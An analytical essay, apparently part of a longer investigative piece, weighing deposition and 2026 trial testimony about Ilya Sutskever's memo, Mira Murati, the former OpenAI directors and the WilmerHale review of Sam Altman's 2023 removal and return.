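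The public knows Sutskever's own wording mostly from what the lawyers read aloud at the deposition. In the published pages, those passages total roughly 130 words of the 52-page memo, including section titles. Much of the rest of the memo was screenshots, and the excerpts reproduce none of them.

### Whether he spent a year gathering evidence

Reuters began its report of the trial testimony by saying that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. Other accounts describe the year differently, including Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), which said that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long.

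| Source | Occasion | What Sutskever did | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, first sentence | Trial, 11 May 2026 | Gathered evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" | About a year |
| Reuters, second sentence | Trial, 11 May 2026 | Thought about taking action to remove Altman | At least a year before the vote |
| Bloomberg | Trial, 11 May 2026 | Thought about concerns with Altman's leadership | About a year |
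| *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* | Deposition, 1 October 2025 | Considered proposing Altman's removal | "At least a year" |

Only the deposition records both the questions and the answers. Eddy asked how long Sutskever had been planning to propose the removal. He said "planning" was the wrong word, because for some time it had not been feasible. She then asked how long he had been considering it, and he said, "At least a year."

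The official trial transcript would show whether he went further in May, but no copy seems to be freely available. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg quotes the question he was answering. Reuters' first sentence could combine two separate answers, one about the year and one about the document.

Sutskever's other statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that he spent a year collecting evidence for the board. He said the directors asked for screenshots only after he had spoken to them, and that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. He also said in the deposition that the process leading up to the removal was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience. According to WIRED, he made the same criticism at trial. He would be less likely to call the process rushed if he had been gathering evidence for the other directors for a year.

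A weaker version of Reuters' claim could still be true. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", and she may have saved messages as the events happened. If so, the material in the memo could have built up over a year or more, even if he assembled it quickly. But it is safest to say that he considered removing Altman for at least a year and compiled the memo after the directors asked for evidence. He could not say when they asked, so we don't know how long he took to compile it.

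The distinction affects how much weight the memo deserves. Collecting evidence for a year might have given Sutskever time to test each story and drop the weak ones, whereas a year of considering means he had made up his mind, or nearly had, before he put the evidence together.

### The wait for a different board

Eddy also asked why the idea had not been feasible. She showed Sutskever a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Keach Hagey wrote that he had been waiting for "board dynamics" that would allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever agreed, and said the condition he had been waiting for was "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". It came about through a series of rapid departures, though he could not remember who had left.

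The board had nine members before Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis left during 2023, so a majority was five votes. Sutskever and the three independent directors had only four. After the second departure, the board had seven members and four votes were a majority.

This majority was also fragile. If the board had filled two of its three empty seats with people friendly to Altman, it would have had eight members, and four votes would again have fallen short. The directors had tried to add members that year but could not agree on whom. In deposition testimony that Heath quoted, Toner said Altman had dragged his feet over adding an expert on AI safety and had generally proposed people with startup experience instead. She agreed that he had contributed to the deadlock, which kept the board small enough for four directors to dismiss him.

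There is little sign that Sutskever engineered the change. Some directors had earlier wanted to remove Zilis after learning that Musk was the father of her children. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had persuaded them to let her stay, according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever's treatment of Toner is harder to interpret. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether the board should ask her to leave, and said that at one point he had expressed support for it. Within weeks he was relying on her vote. The published testimony doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about her or had been hiding from Altman how closely he was working with her.

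OpenAI could fairly say that Sutskever was waiting for his chance to remove a colleague. His defence is that raising the matter with a board friendly to Altman would have achieved nothing and alerted Altman. But Sutskever was a director throughout that year, with his own duty to oversee the chief executive. If he believed that Altman was lying to his executives, he also left Altman in charge of those executives while he waited for the votes.

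## Which of the memo's claims have first-hand support

At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where its accusations had come from. For most of them, he named only Murati.

Eddy asked about four people who could have confirmed or corrected particular claims. Brad Lightcap was the supposed source of the Y Combinator story. Brockman knew why he had left Stripe, Jason Kwon knew what legal advice he had given about GPT-4 Turbo, and Diane Yoon had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. Sutskever had not checked with any of them. Asked why he had not raised the Stripe story with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and he later gave the same answer about the other people the memo named. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* quotes him as saying, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

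Sutskever had a better excuse for not asking Kwon or Brockman. Altman could easily have heard about the question, and Sutskever thought Altman would stop the directors' discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever didn't offer that explanation, and the one he gave makes him look careless, which is a reason to believe it.

The directors could have checked the memo's claims themselves, since it suggested people for them to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on these suggestions, and he had never discussed them with the directors. He also did not know of any director who had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom the memo listed as a witness. The directors did talk to Murati, but hearing a complaint from her did not independently confirm it when she was also the memo's source for it.

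Eddy also asked Sutskever how he saw this two years later. In 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go through a safety review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said he had not since learned facts that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but it is "an invitation for further investigation".

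OpenAI can fairly use those answers to criticize the memo's methods, though Sutskever withdrew none of its accusations. He had come across nothing to change his mind, but that adds little support because he gave no sign of having gone back to Kwon or the others after 2023.

### What Murati told the jury

Jurors heard much of the memo's material from Murati, who had supplied it, in a video deposition they watched five days before Sutskever took the stand. Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether, by the autumn of 2023, she saw Altman as candid, truthful and honest with her. She answered, "Not always," which is milder than the memo's charge of a "consistent pattern of lying". She confirmed the memo's other two opening charges, answering yes when asked whether Altman had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

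The lawyer supplied the wording of those last two charges, so Murati's own descriptions are more useful. Reuters quoted her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She also testified that he was at times deceptive with her and others. But *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she called her criticism "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and stop making her job harder.

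She said the problems continued after Altman came back. He was slow to make decisions, avoided some controversial ones altogether and told people what they wanted to hear, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). A chief executive who tells people what they want to hear will eventually mislead someone, and colleagues who compare notes will conclude that he lied, even if he didn't set out to deceive them.

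Press reports disagree about whom Murati described as "creating chaos". Bensinger and Babu of Reuters report that she said it of Altman, while Bloomberg reports that she said it of Musk. The Reuters version is more likely to be right, because Murati had made the same complaint about Altman in writing. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quoted the document at length and reported that Murati had apparently given it to Altman.

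That document is better evidence than anything she said in 2026. She wrote it about a year before the memo, before there was a lawsuit or a company of her own to promote, and she wrote it for Altman, not for people trying to remove him. She asked him to bring his concerns about her work directly to her, because hearing them from others "undermines the leadership of the company". She also wrote that he often told her that her teams were too slow, while saying he might be wrong because he did not know what was going on. This supports the charge of undermining, but in the passages Field quotes she does not accuse him of lying.

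Altman was also not the only source of the pressure. Murati objected to a goal of $100 million in revenue and to Altman's view that it did not matter how OpenAI reached it. Musk's lawyers alleged in a filing that Heath quoted that Microsoft had told Altman the company needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion.

### Murati's change of side

Murati supplied most of the material against Altman and then helped bring him back. On 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Toner also said that Murati had not wanted the interim post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

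By the end of that weekend Murati was working with Altman. Field reports that the two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." She told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. She also told Nadella that she was not signing something, apparently the board's statement defending Altman's removal. Her signature came first on the staff letter.

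Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". She added that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to Altman's removal. Toner lost her board seat in the affair and had reason to resent Murati. But staff did complain in their letter that the directors had replaced Murati as interim chief executive, and most of the signers cannot have known that she was a main source of the case against Altman.

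Murati's explanation was that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This is consistent with her complaints, since an executive can think that her boss misleads people, want him to stop, and still prefer him to the collapse of the company. She also testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal, and Bensinger and Babu report that she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. This second reason is harder to accept, because she had given the directors much of their evidence and told Altman in a message that night that they had "walked me through all the reasons".

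Murati had a stronger complaint about what the directors told everyone else. However, according to *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article, they kept quiet largely to protect her as their source. He thinks Altman deserved to be dismissed, but he also blames the board for saying so little.

None of this contradicts what Murati said about Altman's conduct. She could support his return without vouching for his honesty, and the messages Field quotes do not show her telling him that the accusations were false. It does cast doubt on her own candour, because she let her staff believe one thing about the removal while the directors knew another, which is close to what she accused Altman of doing. She also now runs a competitor. Her account therefore deserves most weight where a document or another person supports it, and least where it depends on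 her reading of Altman's motives.

### The Deployment Safety Board episode

Murati's testimony gives the most support to the memo's section on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

She then checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel. She testified that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", and called the difference a "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

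Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, because that is the model in this story in both the memo and McCauley's deposition. McCauley listed two other complaints involving safety reviews, one about three enhancements to GPT-4 and one about a test of GPT-4 in India, but neither involved legal advice.

The people in this story knew very different amounts:

- Altman and Kwon knew what Kwon had said to Altman, if they had discussed the matter at all.
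- Murati heard Altman's statement and then Kwon's. She has not been reported as hearing the two men talk to each other.
- Sutskever had Murati's screenshots and her word. Eddy asked him whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and he could say only that he had got this from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB.
- The independent directors had the memo and whatever Murati told them herself.

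Sutskever's failure to call Kwon did less harm here than it seemed to at the deposition, because Murati had already asked Kwon herself. Her account also gives the outcome, which Sutskever did not know. If she is right, nobody released the model without a review. Thezvi implies otherwise when he describes a decision "not to go through the safety board", which he considered defensible in itself. Murati's account is more reliable because she was there and was under oath. The accusation against Altman concerns what he told her about the lawyers, so it does not depend on the outcome.

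Whether Altman lied depends on a conversation that Murati did not hear. He may have invented the legal advice, taken a vague remark from Kwon as permission, or got the advice from another lawyer in the department. The word "misalignment" would fit a misunderstanding as well as a lie. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, Kwon, who was OpenAI's top lawyer, said he had never told Altman this. His denial makes a misunderstanding less likely but does not rule it out, and it comes from a newspaper's account rather than sworn testimony. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer and has little reason to volunteer more.

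Altman told the jury that he disagreed with what Murati and Sutskever had said about him, and he attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This general answer does not explain why he cited the legal department. On present evidence, he probably told Murati something untrue about the lawyers' position, but the evidence that he knew it was untrue is weaker.

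### The memo's other claims

None of the memo's other published claims has support as good as this. Some are not accusations of lying at all.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who has spoken about it | What it amounts to if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Murati, under oath; Kwon, by a press account | A false statement |
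| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Murati, who had it from Lightcap | Paul Graham of Y Combinator denies a firing | Bad management in an earlier job |
| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | No known witness | Nothing about Altman |
| Altman gave Sutskever and Pachocki different accounts | Partly his own experience | Sutskever, under oath | Conflicting assurances |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Murati, under oath, but only about executives in general | Divisive management |
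| Altman would not answer Dario Amodei's demands | Partly his own experience | Sutskever, under oath | A failure to decide |
| Altman retaliated against Murati | Murati, with screenshots | Murati, under oath, but only about being undermined | Abuse of his position |

The Y Combinator story passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, and the published deposition does not show how Lightcap knew.

The wording is also suspicious. The memo describes Altman as "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other" at Y Combinator, which resembles Murati's 2022 complaints of chaos and a "do-everything" approach at OpenAI. Altman may well have run both organisations in the same way. But Murati may also have retold Lightcap's story in terms of her own grievances, or Sutskever may have written it up that way. If the description is really based on Altman's conduct at OpenAI,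 the story is not evidence that he had behaved this way before.

Accounts of Altman's departure from Y Combinator conflict. Press reports after his removal from OpenAI said that his mentor at Y Combinator had asked him to leave. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, publicly denied in 2024 that the firm had fired Altman and said it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Someone could call that being pushed out, but Graham's account includes none of the misconduct alleged in the memo.

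The allegation that Stripe fired Brockman has the weakest support. Sutskever heard it from Murati, and the published pages do not show how she knew. He hedged when he wrote it down, calling it his "understanding" that Stripe had "essentially" fired Brockman. He worked closely with Brockman and could have asked him at any time in the previous eight years. The allegation was damaging to the board's own chair, and including it is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's claim that he was careful about what he included.

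Sutskever had better support for his account of the dispute over Jakub Pachocki, because Altman had made some of the statements to him personally. He would have had to learn from Pachocki what Altman told Pachocki, unless all three men were in the room, and the deposition doesn't make clear whether they were. According to Thezvi's more specific summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman promised each man that he could direct the company's research, and OpenAI lost months of productivity as a result.

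Altman could not have kept both promises, but he may have meant each one when he made it. Murati's remark that Altman told people what they wanted to hear suggests this. Either way, the two researchers would have been misled, and a board could reasonably hold that against Altman. But Sutskever was competing with Pachocki for the role, so he was not a neutral observer, and thezvi writes that he began looking to replace Altman then.

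Murati would be a first-hand witness to the claim about Daniela Amodei, since she was one of the two women Altman supposedly set against each other. Her reported answer at trial was about executives in general and gave no details of this case. Sutskever was a party to the dispute with Dario Amodei, but his knowledge of it was incomplete. His complaint that Altman was indecisive fits Murati's description of Altman as a chief executive who put off controversial decisions.

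The retaliation claim could be more serious than its title, "Subtle Retaliation", suggests. Thezvi, again summarising Hagey, writes that after Murati criticised Altman's management, Altman brought Yoon, the head of human resources, to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Bringing in a third person is a normal precaution when two executives have fallen out, but doing it to keep a complaint from the directors would be an abuse, because they depended on people like Murati to find out how the chief executive behaved. Yoon was the obvious person to ask why Altman had done it.

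## What the other directors, an outside review and Altman have said

The independent directors had their own dealings with Altman, and some of their complaints about him predate the memo by about a year. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described those dealings in 2025 depositions, and the jury watched video of both women on 6 and 7 May 2026. Heath had published longer extracts from the transcripts in January 2026, and jurors may not have heard everything in them.

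### What Toner saw for herself

Robertson and Lopatto reported that Toner said she found out about ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, reports that she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true, and Altman did not tell her in either. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said, and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

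Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis's ties to Musk gave OpenAI good reason to discount her testimony, but Toner has no such ties. Both women knew firsthand, rather than from Sutskever or Murati, that the board had heard nothing.

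Still, this is better evidence of neglect than of lying, because Altman kept quiet about the release rather than misdescribing it. "The board" is also imprecise here. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as executives and presumably knew that the launch was coming, so Sutskever could have told Toner himself.

Toner's account of OpenAI's startup fund is more damaging. OpenAI contributed to the fund, which invested in young companies, and its engineers spent time helping some of them. At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and possible conflicts with OpenAI's own investors, who might not benefit from it. He emailed the board to find out more. In the exchange that followed, Toner said, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman had not told them, although he was supposed to be an independent director, meaning one with no financial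 interest in OpenAI.

Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. Robertson and Lopatto reported that he said he had "temporarily" been its general partner, the person legally in charge, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity and giving anyone else the role would have caused tax problems. That reasonably explains why the fund was in his name, but not why the directors found out only because D'Angelo had gone to a dinner.

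Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and Zilis was uneasy when OpenAI considered a deal with it. But the two men had disclosed their investments to the board, according to Slashdot.

According to Toner, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down from the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The directors had discussed such conflicts in detail and decided to rule out only ties to companies that trained their own advanced models, which Quora did not. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

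Toner then spoke to Altman by phone, and he agreed to talk to D'Angelo about how he communicated with the company. She later learned that he had not. By her account, he had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor.

Toner read the emails and took part in the call, so she is a first-hand witness to the reasons Altman and Brockman gave and to Altman's assurance. She must have learned what Altman said to D'Angelo from someone else, probably D'Angelo himself. She thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively, but Altman may have sincerely objected to a director whose product relied on a rival. Still, if he told one director that he would do something and then didn't, that fits the board's public charge of a lack of candour much better than his silence about ChatGPT does.

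Toner also testified that Altman had wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. She saw the plan as "total disregard for the board's independence". It is poor evidence of dishonesty, though, since Altman told the directors about it before making any contribution.

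### McCauley's six incidents, and D'Angelo's silence

McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018, described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She said the directors had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

McCauley's most quoted phrase was "toxic culture of lying", which appears in the headline of Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the board "was hearing" about a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She did not work at OpenAI, so she was passing on what people inside the company, probably including Sutskever and Murati, had told the directors.

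In the more specific and useful part of McCauley's deposition, a lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents had contributed to Altman's removal. She agreed that all six had, usually in a few words, so the descriptions of the incidents are mostly the lawyer's.

| Incident | How the directors knew | Did it come through Sutskever or Murati? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the discussions | No |
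| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | They had received no notice | No |
| He said the safety board had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4 | The published extract does not explain | Unclear |
| He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without joint safety review | The published extract does not explain | Unclear |
| He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | McCauley knew what she had said, but someone had to tell her about his claim | Possibly Sutskever |
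| He said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Screenshots | Yes, both |

McCauley was better placed to deny the claim about Toner than any other, because Altman had supposedly misquoted her. Whoever told her about it was relying on their memory of Altman's words. Sutskever could plausibly have told her, because he and Altman had discussed whether Toner should go. If he did, the incident is less independent of him than it looks, although McCauley's own denial would still be evidence.

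D'Angelo would be the most valuable witness of the three because he asked about the startup fund, was the director Altman tried to remove, and has kept working with Altman since the vote. But he does not seem to have given a public account of his own. Toner and McCauley describe some of what he did, and his votes are known. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and less than four months later he was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman. He may have decided that the accusations were exaggerated, or that they were true and OpenAI was still better off with Altman.

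### OpenAI's case against the directors

Toner had a personal reason to want Altman gone. Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking her to leave the board over her October 2023 article, and Sutskever had at one point been in favour. OpenAI could therefore argue that Toner voted to remove Altman before he could remove her, and that Sutskever, who wrote the memo, had himself doubted her judgement weeks earlier.

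That is a fair reason to treat Toner's views of Altman's motives with caution. It is a weaker reason to doubt her account of events, since the ChatGPT launch and the attempt to remove D'Angelo both happened months before her article. She has also been fairly consistent. Robertson noted that she had already given some of her testimony in a 2024 podcast.

Toner and McCauley also have a public position to defend. In a 2024 article for The Economist, they argued that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Fortune (2024). A chief executive who deceived his own board would strongly support that argument, but their experience with Altman may equally have led them to that view.

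The charge of inexperience is harder to answer. Sutskever himself blamed it for the "rushed" process, and the directors did skip the obvious step of asking Altman why he had not told them about the fund, or whether Jason Kwon had really given the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, and comparing his answers with the documents. Altman testified that when they dismissed him, they would say only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. They feared that he would obstruct them if he knew their plans, and his earlier attempt to remove D'Angelo makes that fear understandable. But by acting in secret, they gave up their best chance to find out which of his statements were lies and which were mistakes.

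### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens of interviews" with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. It examined the management and governance issues raised with the old board, as well as others it came across, so it very probably considered the memo.

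WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. It also found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company.

Other findings favoured the directors. WilmerHale concluded that their announcement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, had accurately described their decision and reasons. The firm therefore accepted that the directors acted because they thought Altman lacked candour, but this does not mean it agreed with them.

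WilmerHale also found that the directors' motive had not been worry about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. That finding is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involve safety reviews. They could both be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told people about the reviews but did not think the models themselves were dangerous. Murati's testimony that GPT-4 Turbo did go through its review is consistent with this explanation.

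The most important finding for Altman is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This clears him of conduct so serious that the board had to dismiss him. It doesn't settle whether he lied, because a board can dismiss an honest chief executive it no longer trusts or keep one who has misled it. OpenAI's summary contains no conclusion about any particular incident.

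Altman's supporters can reasonably reply that if WilmerHale had found clear lies to the board about something important, it would hardly have concluded only that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That wording is evidence against the worst interpretation of the memo. How strong the evidence is depends on the firm's standard for conduct that requires dismissal, and OpenAI did not publish one.

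Musk's lawyers offered the jury a stricter view from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged them $1,500 an hour. He testified that it was unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give a nonprofit's board complete and reliable information. Molo also asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. But by Murati's account the model was reviewed, so the first part of Molo's assumption was probably wrong. Schizer's opinion about false statements still applies if Altman made them, which was for the jury to decide.

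WilmerHale examined the evidence, but OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, so the public cannot see how the firm assessed it. OpenAI wrote that the firm had "briefed the Special Committee several times", without mentioning a written report or explaining how much the other directors learned. Three new directors joined the board on the day of the announcement. If they and their colleagues received only a spoken account, they had little way to check the committee's conclusions. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

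The committee that hired WilmerHale also had a stake in the outcome. The deal that brought Altman back had created the new board, and a finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis that the deal had ended. This is a good reason to want the full report, though it isn't evidence that WilmerHale softened its conclusions.

Some of the changes that OpenAI announced alongside the review address problems the old directors had complained about. The company strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which an executive in Murati's position could use to report a complaint without relying on private talks with directors.

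### Altman's answers, and the people who backed him

On 12 May, Molo's first question to Altman was "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that when Molo asked whether the jury should trust his testimony, Altman said that was up to the jurors. He denied telling lies to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. When asked whether those people thought he had misled them, he said he could not answer for them.

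Molo then went through a long list of former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty. Some of the accusations went back nearly 15 years to Loopt, a location-sharing startup where Altman had allegedly exaggerated the number of daily users. Gonzalez Rogers eventually wanted Molo to move on. Such a list can persuade a jury, but several of the people on it had worked together and compared notes, and it gave Altman few specific statements to defend. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman told Molo he was not aware of what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified, but that he disagreed with them. That answer is weak because he could not know their testimony was wrong without knowing what it was.

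One of Molo's better examples, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of Altman, was Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. He did not mention an indirect interest he held through another company. The statement may have been literally true, and the interest may have been very small, but senators trying to learn whether he stood to profit would have wanted to know about it. The omission resembles the one Toner described about the startup fund.

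Altman attributed his 2023 dismissal to misunderstandings between him and the directors. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). He would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying.

There is a serious case for believing Altman. The directors never told him which statements they thought were false, so he could not correct or explain them. Outside lawyers with access to former directors later reviewed tens of thousands of documents and did not conclude that he had to be removed. D'Angelo, one of the directors who removed Altman, knew their case and still endorsed him. Within days of the firing, Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied much of that case, both wanted him back. Altman was also running a company that had grown very quickly, where a chief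 executive might easily forget to pass something on or repeat legal advice carelessly.

"Misunderstandings" could explain the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo and perhaps the safety board's approval of the three enhancements. It is a less convincing explanation for the conversation with D'Angelo that Altman had agreed to have, or for the words he allegedly attributed to McCauley. The alleged errors would also have helped Altman release models sooner or remove a director. That could be innocent too, because people rarely complain about mistakes that help them, and the directors may have remembered only the ones that hurt them.

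Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has supported Altman since the review. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," he said in March 2024, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). DW reported that Taylor testified on the same day as Altman. Taylor joined the board after Altman's removal, so he can describe how Altman has treated directors since then, but he did not witness the earlier events.

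Taylor, the chairman, has praised Altman, but his independence is also open to question because Altman helped to choose him. McCauley testified that Altman had favoured Taylor as a director before the removal. As best she could remember, Taylor raised a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him, because he had known Altman for a very long time. At trial Molo showed texts from the weekend after the removal in which Altman, Taylor and Satya Nadella discussed who should sit on a new board. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before coming back, and that the old board had appointed the new one.

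Nadella testified that the directors never gave him a clear explanation, which supports Altman's account that they were unforthcoming with him too, even though Nadella was their largest investor. But directors trying to protect Murati as a source would have sounded vague whether their evidence was strong or weak, so their vagueness is little evidence of whether Altman was honest. Nadella had also invested billions in a company he thought Altman should run.

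### How independent the directors' evidence is

Toner's accounts of ChatGPT, the startup fund and D'Angelo's seat are the best evidence outside the memo that Altman kept things from his board. They do not rely on the memo, and none of them appears in its published parts, which deal mostly with how Altman treated other executives. They support the broad accusation that he was not candid, but they can't confirm the stories Sutskever got from Murati.

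Other parts of the directors' testimony repeat what the two executives had told them. Slashdot reported that Toner's reasons for the removal included "the pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor" and concerns that two members of Altman's inner management team had brought to the board. Those two were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. The GPT-4 Turbo story became public through Murati's testimony, McCauley's deposition and Sutskever's memo, but all three versions came from Murati.

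Sutskever already had doubts about Altman in September 2017, when he and Brockman wrote to Altman during the founders' negotiations that they had not been able to trust his judgements and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Murati did not join OpenAI until 2018, so she cannot have been the source of those doubts. However, they were about Altman's judgement and motives, and Brockman, who shared them, supported Altman in 2023.

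The directors' decision to dismiss Altman depended more on Sutskever than their evidence did. They had known about the ChatGPT launch for about a year and the attempt to remove D'Angelo for about six months, but they did not move to dismiss Altman until Sutskever had gone to Toner with his concerns.

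## Why Sutskever backed Altman's return

Sutskever told the jury that he had backed Altman's return to save the company. His statements and actions in November 2023 mostly fit that explanation, but the record from those days is short. By the time of the trial, he also had reason to want both his vote against Altman and his change of side to look sensible.

### Friday to Monday

Sutskever took a leading part in Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. Within about half an hour of the dismissal, he invited Brockman, one of his closest colleagues, to a video call and told him what the board had done. He then defended the removal at a company-wide meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

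Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. At his deposition, Eddy read him Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he replied that he had not expected cheering, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". When Eddy asked why, he said only, "That's what I thought." *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. If Sutskever expected the staff to be indifferent, he would have seen little need to persuade them.

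Brockman quit that afternoon, as did three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, whose rivalry with Sutskever takes up part of the memo. Altman testified that when the directors dismissed him, he told them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Altman had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but if he is right, the directors had at least one warning before the announcement.

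Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of that weekend, but he also said he joined a board call and then a call with the leaders of Anthropic. He described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He could therefore have missed much of the public campaign for Altman and still have heard the main argument for bringing him back.

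After the board appointed Shear on Sunday, dozens of employees announced they were resigning. The staff letter followed on Monday. Signature counts vary, probably because people kept adding their names. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees, the usual figure is 745, and Field gives over 750. By any of these counts, more than nine in ten employees signed.

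Unlike the others who signed the letter demanding that the board resign, Sutskever was himself a board member. Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that Sutskever had signed, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), so she evidently thought it would matter to Microsoft, which was trying to get Altman reinstated.

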